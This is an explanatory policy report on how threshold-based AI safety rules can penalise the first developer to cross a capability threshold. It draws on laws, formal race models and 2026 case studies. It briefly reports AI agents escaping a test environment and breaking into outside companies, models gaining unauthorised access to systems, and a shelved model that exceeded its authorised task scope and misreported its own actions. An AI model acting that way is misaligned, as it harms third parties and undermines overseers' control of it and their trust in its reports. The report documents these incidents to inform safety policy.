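# Avoiding a First-Mover Penalty When One AI Developer Crosses a Capability Threshold First

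## What a capability threshold is and what follows when a developer crosses one

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which the developer must take extra safety measures. The threshold can instead be set using a stand-in for that ability, such as the amount of computing used in training. The measures may be safeguards against misuse, tighter security around the model, or a hold on releasing the model or training it further until the developer has shown that its safeguards are adequate. Companies began writing such thresholds into their own policies in 2023, and lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have since built on those policies.

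The first developer to cross a capability threshold suffers a first-mover penalty if the rules, or the practice around them, treat it worse than developers that cross later. It then has a reason to test late, keep quiet about its results or rearrange its releases.

### How a developer tests for dangerous abilities

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model could do for someone determined to misuse it, which can be much more than it does for an ordinary customer. The version on sale refuses many harmful requests, and testers can learn little about its underlying ability from a refusal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for managing severe risks, therefore calls for testing a variant that almost never refuses, on its most capable settings and with the best available scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). OpenAI still treats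 the result as a lower bound, because better scaffolding may later bring out more ability.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the capability threshold. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages, from the idea to the release, and include tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. If the scores leave doubt, OpenAI can turn to slower methods such as manual testing by experts, laboratory studies and outside evaluations. Staff compile the automated results in a report, and an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs them alongside other evidence and its own view of how reliable the tests are. The group then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which makes the decision under the oversight of a board committee.

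Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is therefore partly a matter of judgement, and the judgement is getting harder. In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research in its Responsible Scaling Policy. But it added that ruling this out with confidence required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). The company making this judgement also bears the burdens that follow a crossing.

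### From a test result to safeguards or a halt

An "if-then" policy ties the test result to a consequence that the developer has set in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal policy with two measurements. If measured risk reaches a set level, the measured effectiveness of the safeguards must also reach a set level, and if the developer cannot achieve that, development or release stops. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, also uses two thresholds, one for the dangerous ability and another for whether the model, with its safeguards on, is fit to release or train further. A model can therefore cross the ability threshold and still be released if its safeguards are good enough.

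OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds show the mechanism at work. At the lower level, "High", a model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then secure the model against theft and put safeguards against misuse in place before outside release. A model reaches the upper level, "Critical", in either of two ways:

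- with tools but no human help, it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them;
- given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

At this level, further development halts until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

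In 2026 a model, Astra, met that condition. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra discovered and used two zero-days that nobody had planted. Working with experts, it then broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

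OpenAI's response was milder than the words "halt further development" suggest. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested its protections, then judged them sufficient and put the model on general release on 3 September. It also paused certain training runs for two weeks, but it tied that pause to a security incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Under the policy, a halt lasts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides whether they are adequate. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting the policy at the time because its models were reaching levels that the original drafters had only imagined.

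Other companies' policies vary. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, surveyed twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for stopping a release, and eight give conditions for stopping development. Stelling and colleagues also scored twelve policies against risk-management practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. They found that most companies attach phrases like "may consider" to the weightiest steps, including pausing. The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and some of the policies have since changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if adequate protections were not ready before the next level. Anthropic replaced the whole document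 in February 2026.

### Capability, compute and company size

Legislators have mostly relied on quantities that are easier to measure than ability, such as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. A developer can forecast this number before training starts. Measuring it requires no clever prompting, and a developer cannot avoid learning it by declining to run a test.

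Training compute is only a proxy for capability, because two models trained with the same compute can differ in what they can do, and methods improve. In its legislative proposal, *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) would set the threshold at 10^25 operations, but concedes that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall and that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with legal duties and follows the compute thresholds in law, while its Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

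A threshold based on company size places the heavier duties on firms that can afford them, but it doesn't measure anything about a particular model. SB 53 reserves most of its duties for a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun training a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged that their models may come to pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be necessary. A small company can therefore reach the same dangerous capability a year after a large one and have far fewer duties under the law.

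These measures often appear in a single rule, and a drafter has to keep track of what each one determines. In SB 53, compute and revenue determine which developers the law covers. Capability matters only in the thresholds that each large developer must define for itself.

### The duties in law

The EU AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages, puts its heaviest obligations for general-purpose models on providers of models with "systemic risk". The main criterion is training compute, and a provider whose model exceeds the Act's compute threshold must notify the European Commission. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The Code lets signatories set their own capability thresholds, but a passage quoted by METR requires each of them to define measurable risk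 tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. The Commission can fine providers that break the rules, up to a limit tied to worldwide turnover.

California's law works mainly through publication. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. Smaller frontier developers must issue a shorter report when they release a new frontier model. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk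 of death or serious injury.

The statute's definition of an incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, injury or death following the theft of a model or loss of control over it, and a model that deceives its own developer in ways that materially raise the risk. It does not cover test results, so a developer that finds its model can build novel cyberattacks has no 15-day deadline for telling anyone. The state learns of the finding from the developer's next summary on internal use, or the public learns of it when the model is released.

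The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That is less than one day's revenue for a company just over the $500 million annual revenue threshold. Stelling and colleagues note that the penalty also applies when a developer breaches its own framework, though what would count as a breach remains legally unclear. A developer may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

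The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is similar to California's SB 53. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Frontier developers will have to file disclosures, publish detailed documents on how they manage risk, and report safety incidents, and large developers will have the most significant obligations. Late amendments brought the law closer to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, they adopted the same $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new state office will have power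 to write detailed rules. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, count both Illinois and New York among the states that have drawn on SB 53.

None of these duties depends on the order in which developers cross the threshold. Suppose one company with revenue above $500 million trains a model past 10^26 operations in March and another does so in September. Under SB 53, both must publish a framework and report on their models at release, and both face the same maximum fine. The California and New York legislatures used the same risk-based standard to describe the care they expect of developers, "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". As written, these are not first-only rules, meaning rules that burden the first developer to cross a threshold and spare those that follow.

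If the March company still loses more than the September one, the cause must lie outside the wording of the statutes. One possible cause is the companies' own policies. The law lets each developer choose its capability thresholds and what happens at them, so a company that has promised to stop at a given level may stop there while a rival with a vaguer promise continues. Another possible cause is how officials handle a case without precedent.

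### The penalty and the head start

A developer usually gains a lot by being the first to sell a markedly better model, because it has customers to itself until a rival catches up. Any safety requirement that delays the release will reduce those sales. Most or all of that loss may come from the safeguards rather than from being first, since the rival will also lose sales to them when it crosses the threshold.

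In a hypothetical case, developer A crosses a threshold in January and developer B crosses it six months later, in July. Each needs two months to build its safeguards and show that they work, so A releases in March and B in September. A has the market to itself for six months, as it would have with no rule. Each developer loses two months of sales because of the rule, so there is no first-mover penalty.

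Now suppose the reviewers, who have never seen such a model, take five months to clear A and then, with that experience, clear B in two. A releases in June, B still releases in September, and A's head start shrinks from six months to three. Those three lost months are the penalty. A is still ahead of B and may be making a great deal of money, but the penalty remains because the test is whether the later developer got better treatment. The penalty can also put the leader behind. If B had crossed in March instead of July, the same two reviews would have put B on the market in May, a month before A.

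## Where the penalty comes from and how to estimate it

The slow first review in that example is one of five ways a developer can lose out by crossing a capability threshold before its rivals. The other four are promises that bind only the company that made them, government orders written for the first case, publicity for whoever reports, and rivals who copy the first developer's safeguards for free. Each needs a different remedy, so a drafter should find out which are present before choosing a rule.

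### Five sources of the penalty

A safety policy binds only the company that wrote it, so rivals can sell to that company's customers while it pauses. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival labs carried on. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm in that model that convincingly commits to going slower leads its competitors to slow down too. But rivals have little reason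 to be convinced by a promise that the company can rewrite whenever it likes.

Government orders penalise the first developer in a different way. A government with no general rule when a dangerous model appears may well write an order for that model. The order names one company, rests on evidence about one system, and is written while officials are alarmed. When a rival crosses the threshold, say six months later, officials may have relaxed the terms or decided that the risk is tolerable. A drafter can spot the problem by checking whether the order names a company or describes a capability. If it describes a capability, the same terms will apply to the next developer without further action.

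Regulators also use the first application to work out which tests to require and what results are good enough, as drug and device regulators have long done. Qi notes that the EU has struggled to agree on technical standards under its AI Act, and that a standard nobody can define precisely may cause delay instead of testing quality.

The effect of publicity is harder to estimate. A developer that reports a crossing tells its customers, insurers and potential plaintiffs that it has a dangerous model, while a rival that stays silent may have one just as dangerous. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) mentions a related possibility, that small accidents during rapid development could turn the public against AI and shrink the advantage of being first, but leaves it out of its calculations. Rivals also learn from a report that the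 capability is within reach. But some buyers will take the report as evidence that the model is capable, so the publicity may benefit the developer in some markets.

The fifth source is copying. The first developer pays to find out which filters, monitoring and security controls work, and later developers can learn this by reading its published reports or hiring its staff. If A spends $200m on safeguards and B gets equivalent ones for $50m, B saves $150m by coming second. This copying is good for safety, so a rule should aim to share the cost rather than stop the copying.

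To estimate the whole penalty, a drafter can compare what the first developer earns under the rule with what it would earn if every later developer got the same treatment. This comparison requires a timeline because a delay changes who is selling alone and who is sharing the market, which multiplying the months of delay by monthly profit would miss.

### Three developers over twelve months

In this illustration, developer A crosses the threshold in month 0, B in month 4 and C in month 9. Each could release on the day it crosses. A company selling alone makes $300m a month in profit. Two make $120m each, and three make $60m each. A hold lasts six months and costs the developer $200m in safeguards. The illustration runs to the end of month 12.

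With no rule, A earns $1,200m from four months of selling alone, $600m from five months of sharing the market with B, and $180m from three months of sharing it with both rivals, for a total of $1,980m. B earns $780m.

Now suppose a first-only rule, under which the hold applies only to A. A cannot sell until month 6. B releases in month 4 and has the market to itself for two months, which is worth $600m. A then earns $360m in the three months it shares the market with B and $180m in the last three months, less the $200m for safeguards.

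| Profit over 12 months ($m) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1,980 | 780 | 180 |
| First-only rule, A reports in month 0 | 340 | 1,140 | 180 |
| First-only rule, A stays silent until B reports in month 4 | 1,740 | −80 | 240 |

The rule costs A $1,640m. If B and C had faced the same six-month hold, A would have earned $1,240m, so $740m of the loss comes from the hold itself. The other $900m is the first-mover penalty, which comes from treating A differently from B and C. B makes $360m more than it would with no rule.

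A can earn much more by not reporting that it has crossed the threshold. It keeps its model off the market until B crosses and reports in month 4. The rule then treats B as the first developer and holds its model until month 10. A releases in month 4 as a follower, with no hold and no safeguard costs, and sells alone until C arrives in month 9. Those five months bring in $1,500m. One month beside C adds $120m, and two months with all three on the market add another $120m. A's total is $1,740m, which is $1,400m more than it would earn by reporting first.

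That figure depends on B reporting promptly, which would leave B $80m down at the end of the year. If B also keeps quiet until C reports in month 9, A and B each earn $360m, only $20m more than A would have earned by reporting at the start. If nobody reports all year, A earns nothing and forgoes the $340m it could have had. A is therefore tempted to wait only if it believes that some rival close behind is more willing to report than A is. A first-only rule can end up burdening the most candid developer, whether or not it crossed first.

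### When a developer will report

Call the gain from waiting G, the chance that the regulator finds out p, and the fine F. A developer that reports at once earns some amount R. One that waits earns R + G, but expects to lose p × F in fines. It will report only if R is larger than R + G − pF, which simplifies to:

G < p × F

To deter waiting, the fine must therefore exceed the gain from waiting (G) divided by the chance of detection (p). For a gain of $1.4bn, the fine must exceed $14bn if the chance of detection is 10%, about $4.7bn if it is 30%, and about $1.6bn if it is 90%.

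The calculation assumes that A keeps its extra profit even when the regulator catches it. If the regulator can take that profit back, A gains only when it escapes detection, so the condition becomes (1 − p) × G < p × F and the necessary fine falls to about $3.3bn. F should also include A's other losses on discovery, such as lost customers or the cost of lawsuits. A drafter can't set these losses, but for a company that depends on trust they could be larger than any fine.

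Existing fines in the United States are far below these amounts. At a 30% chance of detection, California's maximum of $1m per violation means an expected fine of $300,000, against a gain of $1,400m. To reach the $4.7bn needed to offset that gain, the state would have to prove more than 4,600 separate violations. New York's $3m maximum for repeat violations would still require more than 1,500. And since California's 15-day reporting duty does not cover test results, failing to report one may not be a violation at all. The EU's turnover-based maximum suits the problem better because it can grow with the company, but an illustrative limit of 5% would reach $4.7bn only for a company with annual revenue above $93bn.

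A legislature with fines of this size therefore cannot make a first-only rule work by threatening developers who hide. It has to raise the chance of detection or shrink the gain from waiting. Shrinking the gain is easier, since much of it comes from the rule itself.

The condition also implies that a developer will be most tempted to stay silent in a close race, which is also when officials are least likely to know who is ahead. If we leave C out of the example and still assume that B reports as soon as it crosses, A gains $1,520m by waiting when B is four months behind and $1,280m when B is six months behind. The gain disappears at a lag of about eight and a half months. Beyond that, A does better to report, serve its hold and sell alone before B arrives.

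A developer that plans to wait also has reason to avoid producing evidence. If it never runs the decisive test, there is no result for an employee to leak or an inspector to find, so p falls. It will also want to know how far its rivals have got while hiding its own position. While it waits, it can use the unreleased model for its own research, which adds to G even without sales.

The penalty may also lead a developer to release sooner. Suppose A skips the test and releases in month 0 as if its model were below the threshold. B still reports in month 4 and serves the hold, so A sells alone until month 9 and earns $2,940m over the year. That is $2,600m more than it would earn by reporting, so with a 30% chance of detection, only a fine above about $8.7bn would deter it. Detection is more likely once outsiders can probe the model, but even at 60% the fine would have to exceed $4.3bn. This is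 worse for the public than silence because the dangerous model is on sale without the safeguards.

### Why developers rush in the formal models

The example takes the crossing dates as given. In formal models of AI races, developers choose their speed, safety precautions or release dates, and in most of these models competition makes them less careful.

An early and much-cited one is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of n teams has a random level of ability between 0 and μ (mu) and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everybody. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e stands for the enmity between teams. If no team knows anyone's ability, including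 its own, each one chooses

s = μ / (e × n),

or full safety if that number comes to more than 1. Take μ and e both equal to 1. Two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Cutting corners pays less when ability matters more (a higher μ) or when teams mind less about losing (a lower e).

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues get a similar result from a different set-up, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed. They also find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer the catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise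 or lower the risk depends on whether the market is above that critical size.

In Qi's model, two developers choose when to release their AI systems. The systems improve and become less harmful over time, but whoever releases first takes the larger share of the market. Both developers would like to wait, but each fears that the other will release just before it does. In the baseline case, the first to release takes 70% of the market, and release comes at time 0.38, while the best date for society would be 2.64 (the units are arbitrary). A minimum quality standard can move release to the best date. A tax equal to the harm moves it only to 0.78, because the tax doesn't address the fear of releasing second.

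The payoffs in Qi's preprint, which Qi marks as preliminary, do not support its further claim that compulsory waiting periods backfire. Qi argues that if developers must freeze a model when they submit it for review, they will submit earlier to keep their place in the race, and the public will get worse models. But a fixed delay pushes back everyone's income by the same amount, whatever date they submit. This multiplies every possible profit by the same factor, so the best date to submit does not change. Developers would submit the model they would otherwise have released, and the public would get it later. Freezing does prevent developers from using the waiting time to make the model safer. Qi accepts that a delay raises quality if developers may keep improving the model during the wait.

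### Letting a rival go first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can also make developers too slow. In its model, two firms choose whether to release now or in the next period. Each technology may be unsafe, in which case releasing it causes a catastrophe and the firm pays for part of the damage. A firm that waits sees what happens to its rival and can also test in private, though the test may miss a danger. If both technologies are safe, a firm that released first keeps a share k of the market, always more than half.

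To see how the rush arises, suppose a safe release earns 1 per period and an unsafe one loses 1, with a 55% chance of being unsafe. Releasing now loses 0.10 on average. Suppose also that the two firms' technologies are either both safe or both unsafe, and that testing is perfect, so waiting one period would remove the danger. If the first firm to release keeps 90% of the market, its expected gain from releasing early is 0.45 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.18. That outweighs the 0.10 loss, so both firms release now, although they would earn more between them by waiting. At a 60% share, the gain is only 0.045, and both wait. At 70%, each firm releases now if it expects the other to and waits if it doesn't. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out".

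With a weaker test that catches only 75% of unsafe systems, a higher chance of being unsafe (60%), and a 60% share for the first firm, a firm that goes first alone can expect to earn 0.04, while the one that waits can expect 0.16. The two technologies are alike, so the waiting firm learns what it needs to know from the other's release. Neither goes first, although together they would earn more if one did. At still higher levels of risk the distortion disappears, because firms would hold back whether or not they were competing.

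This is the copying problem from the list of sources, but with information instead of safeguards. In Choi and colleagues' model, the second firm waits so that it can learn from the first. A first-only rule would give it another reason to wait, because waiting would also let it avoid the hold.

There is something to be said for that. When the possible harm is very large and the two periods count about equally, Choi and colleagues find that society does best if neither firm releases early, and they recommend reducing the advantage of being first. Abraham and colleagues' model of two countries racing to AGI points the same way. Each country can accelerate or keep to a slower baseline, and acceleration by either one imposes a shared cost on both. Both will accelerate if

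(0.5 − x) × (prize for first − prize for second) > shared cost,

where x is the slower country's chance of winning when only the other accelerates. If the prizes are 100 and 40 and x is 0.3, the left side is 12. Cut the first prize to 60 and it falls to 4, so a much smaller danger is enough to make mutual restraint stable. On this reasoning a first-mover penalty might cool the race.

When a threshold rule imposes a hold based on what a developer admits to having found, cutting the reward for being first also cuts the reward for admitting to having crossed the threshold. Choi and colleagues' firms also keep their test results private, but they don't face this problem because no legal duty depends on those results. A policy that reduced the first developer's market advantage without depending on its reports would avoid the problem. Choi and colleagues suggest one such policy, public support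 for open-source and open-weight AI.

### Where the models disagree

One disagreement is about whether the risk of a shared catastrophe makes developers careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it does not. The country in second place faces the same chance of total loss whatever it does, so waiting doesn't make it safer, while racing offers some chance of control. Making developers liable for harm, or sharing the prize, weakens the incentive to race.

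*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a different answer because its firms can affect the risk. Two firms choose their speed from moment to moment while safety research advances at its own steady rate. The chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises as the leader gets further ahead of safety. Both firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader advances a chosen distance beyond safety, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can be an equilibrium. Faster safety research and more patient firms also favour pausing.

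The leader in that model voluntarily accepts something like a first-only hold, because the alternative might destroy its business. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could bring countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Some safeguards may even benefit the developer that adopts them. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a lab decides whether to give defenders early access to a model that attackers could also use, and early access is the lab's best choice in 80–95% of the simulated cases. Where that holds, the gain from hiding a crossing is smaller than the three-developer example suggests, because A would have delayed its general release anyway.

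For a reporting rule, the most important disagreement between the models is whether knowing more about teams' capabilities makes a race more or less dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it makes the race more dangerous, because a team that finds it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, cuts corners on safety. With two teams, and μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when nobody knows anyone's ability, and 67% whether every team knows only its own ability or everyone's. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that keeps its internal models out of sight until it deploys them can build up a lead before its rival can respond.

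The two results differ because they make different assumptions about whether developers can react to each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to what the others then do. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and adjust, so when progress is visible, one firm can respond to another's sprint, which makes sprinting less worthwhile. Real developers revise their plans often, so the second assumption is more realistic for a rule that will operate over years. But in the last weeks before a release, when plans are hard to change, telling the whole industry that a rival is just behind could still have the effect that Armstrong and colleagues describe. A confidential report to a regulator avoids that danger but gives rivals no information to respond to.

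## What AI developers did in 2026 when they reached a threshold first

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model or announced that they had crossed, or might have crossed, a threshold. No statute required either company to stop. They acted largely under their own policies, and part of what OpenAI did was a response to a security incident, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence of what a developer would do under a binding rule. It is better evidence of what a developer loses by holding back, whether rivals do the same, and how much a developer will reveal.

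### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. On 9 June it generally released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. An Anthropic product head called that release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

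Anthropic's visible loss was nine weeks of general sales of its most capable model. How much of that business a rival could take depends on how far behind the rival is, and two rough indications suggest a lag of several months. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. OpenAI first suspected that one of its own models had reached a critical level on 7 August, exactly four months after Anthropic's announcement. The companies use different tests, so neither figure properly measures the lag. But both are much longer than nine weeks, and Fable 5 had been on sale for twelve weeks when OpenAI released Astra, so Anthropic seems to have kept its lead despite giving up some early income.

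OpenAI appeared to follow Anthropic's example within days, when it limited a new cybersecurity product to selected partners. The website Claw Times gives two reasons to doubt this was imitation. OpenAI had been running a similar programme for vetted organisations since February, and the new product was separate from ChatGPT, so limiting it did not delay a new general model. By September, though, OpenAI was also giving only a small group initial access to its main model's most advanced hacking abilities.

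Anthropic's announcement also pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper, Axios reports. The publicity could have penalised Anthropic alone, but by August OpenAI faced the same voluntary federal review, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The government had not published the details of the review, so outsiders could not check whether it treated the two companies alike.

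### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 4 June, five days before it released Fable 5, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let the world pause AI development together. On 28 July, employees across the industry made a related request in an open letter, Pacing the Frontier. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists. The blogger Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324.

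The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it does not ask for a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

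Its signatories argue that no single laboratory can slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". They are describing the first source of the penalty, a promise that binds only the company making it. Their view deserves weight because some of them would have to decide whether to slow down. But it is also convenient for a company that would rather not, and it leaves out the length of the slowdown, even though a company might easily survive a month's delay but be ruined by a year's.

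### Astra

OpenAI was already slowing down when the letter appeared, or began to soon afterwards. On 21 July it had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped their test environment during a hacking test and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach only a week after it happened. On 7 August, internal tests of a different model, Astra, suggested that it might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI disclosed this the same day, more than three weeks before it confirmed the result.

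OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tried out its safeguards in smaller runs. It had also stopped research jobs in which models could run code or reach the internet, and was restarting them one at a time as each met a stricter security standard. The large run resumed on 28 August, and Astra went on general release on 3 September, 27 days after the first finding.

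The Hugging Face breach, rather than the threshold, probably caused most of the halt. Earlier in the week of the Astra result, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the company was slowing testing while it improved its security. A spokesperson told Fortune that the release was late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face", and because the company then took extra time over safety. The Astra finding itself led OpenAI to extend its monitoring requirement from training and evaluations to every use of the model with tools, and to apply its strictest security controls to all work on the model.

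OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the only figure it gave was for monitoring, which takes computing power equal to about 20% of the inference (running models, as opposed to training them) that it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say what share of its total computing it monitors. If that share were a tenth, the overhead would be 2% of the total. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost of monitoring on to customers.

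The pause may also have helped OpenAI keep researchers. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. The three-developer example in the previous section omits this benefit, but a drafter estimating a real company's loss from a hold should subtract the value of keeping people who would otherwise resign.

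Anthropic did not match the pause. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI set out its measures, Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. It was already selling Fable 5. If Anthropic was right, OpenAI was catching up with precautions that its rival had already taken, and the difference between them was not a first-mover penalty. The evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after testers mistakenly gave them internet access. METR reviewed the risk report in October and agreed that the danger of catastrophic harm was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and only secondarily to the safeguards.

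### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was due to power ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, from October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the scope of its authorised task and the other of whether it reported its own actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

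OpenAI therefore shelved this model because of its behavior, not because it had crossed a new capability threshold. The case still helps to show what a developer loses by giving up a release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had put GPT-6 Astra on sale at the start of September and released two more models, Sol and Luna, about a week before the cancellation. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so OpenAI lost roughly a month or two of whatever GPT-6.1 would have added to its existing products. A company that released one big model a year would have lost far more from the same decision.

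Anthropic was releasing a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, as OpenAI withdrew its own. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic had no obvious reason to hold back because a competitor's model had failed a test, so the lack of matching restraint is little evidence of unfair treatment. It would matter if Opus 5.5 had the same faults and Anthropic had released it anyway, but only running the same test on both models could settle that. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI with the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it.

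### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's policy also sets a threshold for the speed of the company's own research. The company reaches it if it observes that AI has helped double the pace of progress, or expects that it will, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. The doubling must not come mainly from extra staff or computing power, and progress must look likely to speed up further.

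In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was accelerating its work, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, it wrote that a factor above two overall "seems plausible" (quoted in Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR read both versions and calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

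METR also carried out a broader investigation at Anthropic's invitation from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing. METR took no payment but used free computing credits from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

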